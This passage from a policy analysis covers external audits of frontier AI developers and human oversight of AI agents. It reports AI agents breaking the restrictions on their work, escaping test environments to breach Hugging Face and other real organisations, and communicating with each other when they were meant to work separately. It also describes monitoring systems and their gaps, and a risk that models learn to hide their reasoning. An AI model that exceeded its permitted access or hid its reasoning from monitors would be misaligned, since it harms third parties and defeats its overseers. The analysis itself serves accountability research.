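The European rules have the clearest legal basis. Under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, signatories must test their most capable models internally and also have qualified outside evaluators test them. Outside testing isn't required if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if a company searches early and can't find a suitable evaluator. The code also requires assurance for the board, but Gomez and colleagues point out that companies may decide how to source and organise it.

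Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the AI Act behind it applies to them either way. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Those experts would work for the Commission, so the developer couldn't choose them or narrow their task.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier draft would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. Illinois' SB 315 requires independent audits of frontier developers. The Gujarat results suggest that the effect of any such law depends heavily on who picks the auditor and whether anyone repeats part of the audit.

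Two other Californian bills dealt with auditors and certifiers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Certification would have been voluntary. Developers choosing a certifier would have had the same reason as Gujarat's factories to prefer a lenient one, although the state could have withdrawn its approval from certifiers that were too lax. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill, in that form, would have required frontier developers to undergo an audit.

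The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more of the necessary parts. Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026, and the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. OpenAI has since said its outside assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

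A signatory that dropped its auditor would therefore face criticism and perhaps a displeased president, but no legal penalty under the accord. That may be enough to deter companies while AI safety is in the news, but it is a poor basis for a check that has to continue for years.

### Outside evaluators before September 2026

Outside evaluators traditionally received a model shortly before its release and tried to make it misbehave. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes variations such as inviting experts to try the model on real tasks or asking outsiders to review the company's test methods. Such evaluators learn a lot about one model but little about the company.

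METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a step towards assessing whole companies. METR asked each participating developer for its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and for non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR could disclose only the non-public information that participants approved. The exercise isn't tied to a product launch, and METR intends to repeat it, so a company can't avoid it by keeping a model internal.

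An embedded evaluator works inside the company for a period. METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August for the review that found weaknesses in its internal systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the laptops they used never left the building. The researchers wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted.

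The separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident was even shorter, which limited the value of its access to records. Its three researchers spent six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

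### The September pledges

On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to having embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. This is a demanding standard, because an employee can search the company's chat channels, ask almost anyone a question and follow up something odd without getting permission first.

Little public evidence shows how far Anthropic has carried out its pledge. *OpenAI шукає загрози у власному ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report from РБК-Україна, says Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access, but gives no dates, scope or publication terms. If the report is right, Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI. The claim needs a better source, preferably a statement from METR about what its researchers could and couldn't see.

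OpenAI was more open about its terms. Ten days after the pledge, it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay makes sense for a security hole that thieves could exploit, but less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

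### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, Transluce builds tools for understanding how models behave, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the terms that thezvi quotes. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

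| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research: six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records, and staff approved by OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be left out, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
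| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to OpenAI's terms |
| Transluce: six weeks from early December | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | One report, with redactions. Nothing in public about models used only internally |
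| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems | Lessons and findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Transluce's terms are the most fully described. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

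That last provision is the best part of the agreement. It gives Transluce access to the board much like an internal auditor's, so managers can keep a finding from the public but not from the directors who can halt a release. Its value depends on the committee reading the report and having time to question the people who wrote it.

Under an unusual rule, Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo and Transluce can both explain how redactions affected their work, which is an improvement on what METR and Redwood could do in the summer.

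### How far this falls short of an employee's access

OpenAI calls the assessors' access deep, but Transluce says its own isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

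OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. OpenAI has good reasons for some of the limits. An evaluator with free access to the company's research could deliberately or accidentally reveal its secrets to a competitor, and screening staff for conflicts of interest also protects the assessment.

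The approved list is harder to defend. The most useful witness in the filter example is the reviewer who found four bad answers, and nobody choosing witnesses in advance would have thought of her. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says Apollo can suggest names, but Apollo can only suggest people it has heard of. OpenAI could protect its secrets by restricting what employees may discuss, and still let any employee approach an assessor in private.

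Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that an independent investigation wouldn't give the company so much say over what assessors examine. It also notes that METR's task is narrower than the one METR proposed in October. METR wanted the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. All three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn also criticised the terms. They have a dispute with the company, but in his last week there one of them, Mikita Balesni, saw outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access.

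thezvi makes what seems the most important criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In the terms used by Gomez and colleagues, OpenAI has commissioned work on models and monitoring systems, but nothing on governance. An assessor could give its models a good report without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the evidence before a release, or who had ordered the pauses in the summer.

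The agreements also have few of the features that worked in Gujarat. OpenAI chose the assessors, can veto individual members of their staff, and will decide whether to invite the assessors back. Transluce refused payment, which removes one source of pressure, but a non-profit that depends on access for its research still has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. Goodfire is the least independent of the four, since its work is meant mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

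### Apollo's complaint

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were disagreeing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). That part was reinforcement learning.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff. He said Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a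 specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell how serious the restriction is.

Both descriptions could be accurate. The largest run ever involves a great deal of material, but it is still one part of one model's training. Among other things, Apollo agreed to assess whether models had tried to subvert their developers during internal use, which can't be determined from records of a training run.

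Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Financial auditors sometimes do the same, issuing a "disclaimer of opinion" when a company withholds too much evidence. American regulators generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts with a disclaimer attached, so the company has a strong reason to find the missing documents. OpenAI faces no such consequence if Apollo's report is inconclusive, but it could create one by promising not to release the model until an assessor has seen enough to reach a view.

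## What changes when AI agents do much of the work

The assessors now at OpenAI are there mainly to examine its AI models, many of which work as agents. An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Frontier AI companies give agents a large share of their engineering and research, but don't include them in the headcount. A figure like Anthropic's 5,300 employees therefore understates how much activity its managers have to track.

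### More agents than employees

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. That is nearly six for each of the company's 5,300 employees at the end of September, or ten each using The Information's lower employee count from May. The agents are unlikely to be spread evenly. According to the Russian summary of an internal report, 56% of the staff are technical. If only they run agents, each has about ten, based on the September headcount.

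An agent isn't equivalent to an employee, since it may run one test for five minutes and stop. The number that run in a week may therefore be far higher than 30,000. The number of decisions agents make is a better measure of how much there is to check. Anthropic's monitoring system analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 190,000 per employee. If checking each one took a person ten seconds, every employee would have to spend about 520 hours a month on it, roughly three times a normal working month.

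Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and no area that Anthropic measured is fully autonomous. The share of code that Claude writes rose from the 80% reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* to over 90% in September, according to Rai, who cites the prospectus.

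Anthropic reported all these figures about itself. Its paper *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company's own models made the ratings behind the 26%. The figures also don't show who decided what Claude should work on.

### What happens to a manager's span

A company can shut an agent down or retrain the model behind it, but the agent has no salary, licence or career to lose. It can't answer for a decision the way a senior manager at a British bank can, so each agent needs a human owner who answers for what it does.

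A manager with eight engineers who each run ten agents still has a formal span of control of eight, but she is responsible for the work of eight people and eighty agents. Each engineer has a span of ten, often without ever having managed anyone. Agents that start other agents add further layers. In Williamson's model, if 90% of intentions survive each layer, adding two layers of agents below four layers of people would reduce the share that survives all the layers from 66% to 53%. The company can avoid some of this loss by giving every agent the same written instruction directly, like a memo to all staff. But if the instruction is ambiguous, thousands of agents may misread it in the same way.

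Graicunas's exception for independent work matters even more for agents than for people. An engineer can probably supervise ten agents, and perhaps a hundred, if each runs a separate test. She can't if they affect each other's work, and she may not know that they do. OpenAI intended the agents in its July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation to work separately, but outside investigators found about 1,200 that had been in contact with each other, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

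### Review becomes the scarce resource

An owner who can't watch her agents can still check what they produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) examines how this check changed among 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, each developer proposed about 1.8 times as many code changes as before. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

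If those figures apply to the same period, people reviewed nearly 40% more changes per developer than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about fivefold, from 11 to 58 for every 100 changes a developer originally made.

The available measures of quality didn't get much worse. The company accepted about the same share of proposed changes. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose 1.4-fold per developer, less than changes overall. He and colleagues caution that the acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality once review has become lenient or automated. The number of reverts has a similar weakness, because somebody has to notice a fault before undoing it, and people were looking at a smaller share of the changes. When people did review AI-written changes, they don't seem to have approved them carelessly. These changes received about 9% more human comments and took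 about 20% longer from first review to acceptance, although they were also larger.

Public code shows a similar decline in human review among some contributors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the repositories of 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents explain only part of the low rate.

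*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted changes without explicit review. Changes from contributors who didn't own the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members, whereas a company wants its code owners to check outsiders' changes more closely. Perhaps the outsiders did easier tasks, and a frontier AI company may be stricter with its private code.

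Human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder. Suppose review takes a fifth of the time needed to make a change, and agents do everything else ten times faster. The whole process is then 3.6 times faster, and review takes 71% of the new total time. A manager who wants to go faster still will look at review first.

Anthropic had the same problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns. By spring 2026 the company was producing them faster than it could vet them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, which it reinstated only after fixing them. Stopping production until review catches up is expensive, but it is probably the only reliable way to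 keep a backlog from lowering standards. Even so, the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic relies on automated checks for most agent activity. One system examines every action on its main platform before it takes effect, and in August it blocked about 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. Fifty may be the right number if the automated review is good at picking the serious cases. Anthropic could test this by having people read a random sample of the rest. The sample would need to be large, because even if they read 300 transcripts and found no serious cases, the review could still be missing up to about 1,000 a week.

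### Tracing an agent's act to a person

When an AI agent changes a file, an investigator needs to know which agent did it, who started it and what it had permission to do. The name "Claude" isn't enough to identify the agent, since thousands of agents may run on the same model. The table shows an invented record for an agent that tests the chemistry filter.

| Entry | Invented example |
| --- | --- |
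| Identity | Run 58213, using Model 4.2, from 10:05 on Tuesday 9 June |
| Owner | Samira Khan, engineer |
| Task | Send the filter 5,000 dangerous requests and count how many it lets through |
| Limits | May query filter version 12 but not change it. No internet access. Ends after six hours |
| Delegation | May start up to 20 other agents, each with its own identity and with the same limits or narrower ones |
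| Log | Every action, in storage that no agent can alter |

The company also needs a rule on who answers for a chain of agents. A sensible default is that Khan answers for all 21, because she chose the task and the limits. If her agent asks another team's agent for help, that team's owner answers for how its agent responds. If an agent exceeds its limits because the company's containment failed, the owner of the containment answers for that, though Khan may still have to explain why she ignored an alert.

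In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), Tobin South and colleagues proposed a way for machines to check the first part of such a record. It extends the standards that websites already use for logins. One digital token identifies the person, another identifies the agent, and a third links the two and sets out what the agent may do and for how long. A service can check these tokens before it gives the agent access. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and colleagues argued for tying agents' actions to people or companies who can be held accountable for them. Both papers are proposals, so they offer little evidence of how well this works in a large company. Tokens can limit which services an agent uses, but they can't ensure that it uses them for the intended purpose.

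AI companies use some of these devices. Anthropic now requires internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating, and it has reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. OpenAI had let many research workloads share one credential for a software service, according to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. When agents share a credential, the service's log can show that one of them used the credential but not which one. OpenAI removed that credential from new workloads in early July. Yet *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers, had already recommended making agents attributable and monitoring them automatically. Neither company seems to have published a rule on who is accountable for a chain of agents.

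### The Hugging Face incident as a failure of organisation

In July 2026, agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. The table tracks what people at the two companies knew and did, based on OpenAI's technical report and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026).

| Date, 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent breaking the restrictions on its work |
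| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the evaluation. On-call staff advise that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders open a security incident. Their leaders don't realise the significance of what the agents have been doing |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
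| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | Another alert prompts a wider investigation at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |

OpenAI's staff noticed the first signs about six weeks before the breach, but Hugging Face was the first to notice the breach itself. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the breach to trace it to its own agents. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. If Hugging Face had missed the breach too, OpenAI might have taken longer.

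The late May observation resembles the warnings that didn't reach NASA's senior managers because of how the agency was structured. One team knew something important, but the people who later had to judge the danger didn't understand it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

OpenAI's published accounts don't show who owned the evaluation, who accepted the advice of 27 June to let it continue, or who could have overruled that advice. OpenAI promised afterwards to clarify who may stop or restart work after such incidents, so staff may well have been unsure at the time.

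The evaluation also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI already used on most of its internal coding agents. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Such estimates are a poor basis for deciding what to monitor, because one purpose of an evaluation is to find out what a model can do.

OpenAI has since required monitoring for evaluations and reinforcement learning runs in which its more capable models use tools, which takes about 20% extra computing. It is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who decides whether to pause work, notify outsiders or restart. It is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people alerted don't respond.

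To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the records from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The September breach that led to a further pause was a better test, because OpenAI had already used the July incident to improve its monitors. The system flagged the September breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Agents can do a lot in 18 minutes, but this was far quicker than in July, or than the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to notice the Medicare access.

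The outside investigation doesn't supply the missing information about who decided what. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but none of the three earlier occasions when OpenAI's staff could have stopped it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its own processes for that period.

### Anthropic's outside evaluations

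OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months.

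The incidents happened in environments run by Irregular, an evaluation company. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environments had internet access when Anthropic thought they had none. Neither company knew until the review. As with the Nimrod's safety case, each organisation may have been somewhat reassured by the other's involvement. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a good rule for any company that hires contractors, since otherwise the company and the contractor can each wait for the other to check.

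In August Anthropic wrote that its work on overseeing agents had "missed" evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally relied on automated review of a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release checks hadn't revealed that its models could misbehave this badly.

Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify each environment before use, state in writing what is in scope, and monitor evaluations continuously. The monitor must be able to end a run and alert a person. Anthropic had promised more rigorous checks on its suppliers in July, but it didn't explain in the August post how it will find out whether they follow the new practices. Representative Greg Casar's office objected in a letter to Anthropic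 that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The objection seems fair, since the review began only after a competitor's announcement.

### Whether agents make a company easier to control

A company of agents could plausibly be easier to control than a company of people. Agents can leave a record of every action and much of the reasoning behind it, a level of monitoring that few employees would tolerate. A chief executive could have the records of 30,000 agents searched overnight instead of relying on four layers of managers for summaries. An agent also has no career to protect, so it should have less reason than an employee to keep quiet about a problem.

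Investigators can test agents in ways they can't test people. Anthropic is rerunning its models with small changes to their environments to find out why they behaved as they did. Investigators can't rerun a product manager's decision to see whether he would have approved the filter without a call from the head of sales. OpenAI could also test new monitoring against old records.

The same incidents show that a record achieves little if nobody reads it. Anthropic had stored the evidence since April and found it within a day of looking. Searching can take little effort, so companies have little excuse for not doing it routinely. The records may become less informative, though. Anthropic discovered this year that it had accidentally trained on models' written reasoning in some runs, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide what it is really thinking. The three researchers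 OpenAI dismissed had warned that new model designs might also make reasoning harder to read.

Agents' records also leave out most of what a company needs for accountability. OpenAI's report gives the times of some of its agents' actions to the minute, but the public doesn't know who decided that the evaluation could continue on 27 June. For now, agents seem likely to make it easier to establish what happened but harder for people to follow events as they happen. Whether top managers gain control overall depends on how many agents they allow per available reviewer, and on whether somebody has accepted responsibility for each agent before it starts.
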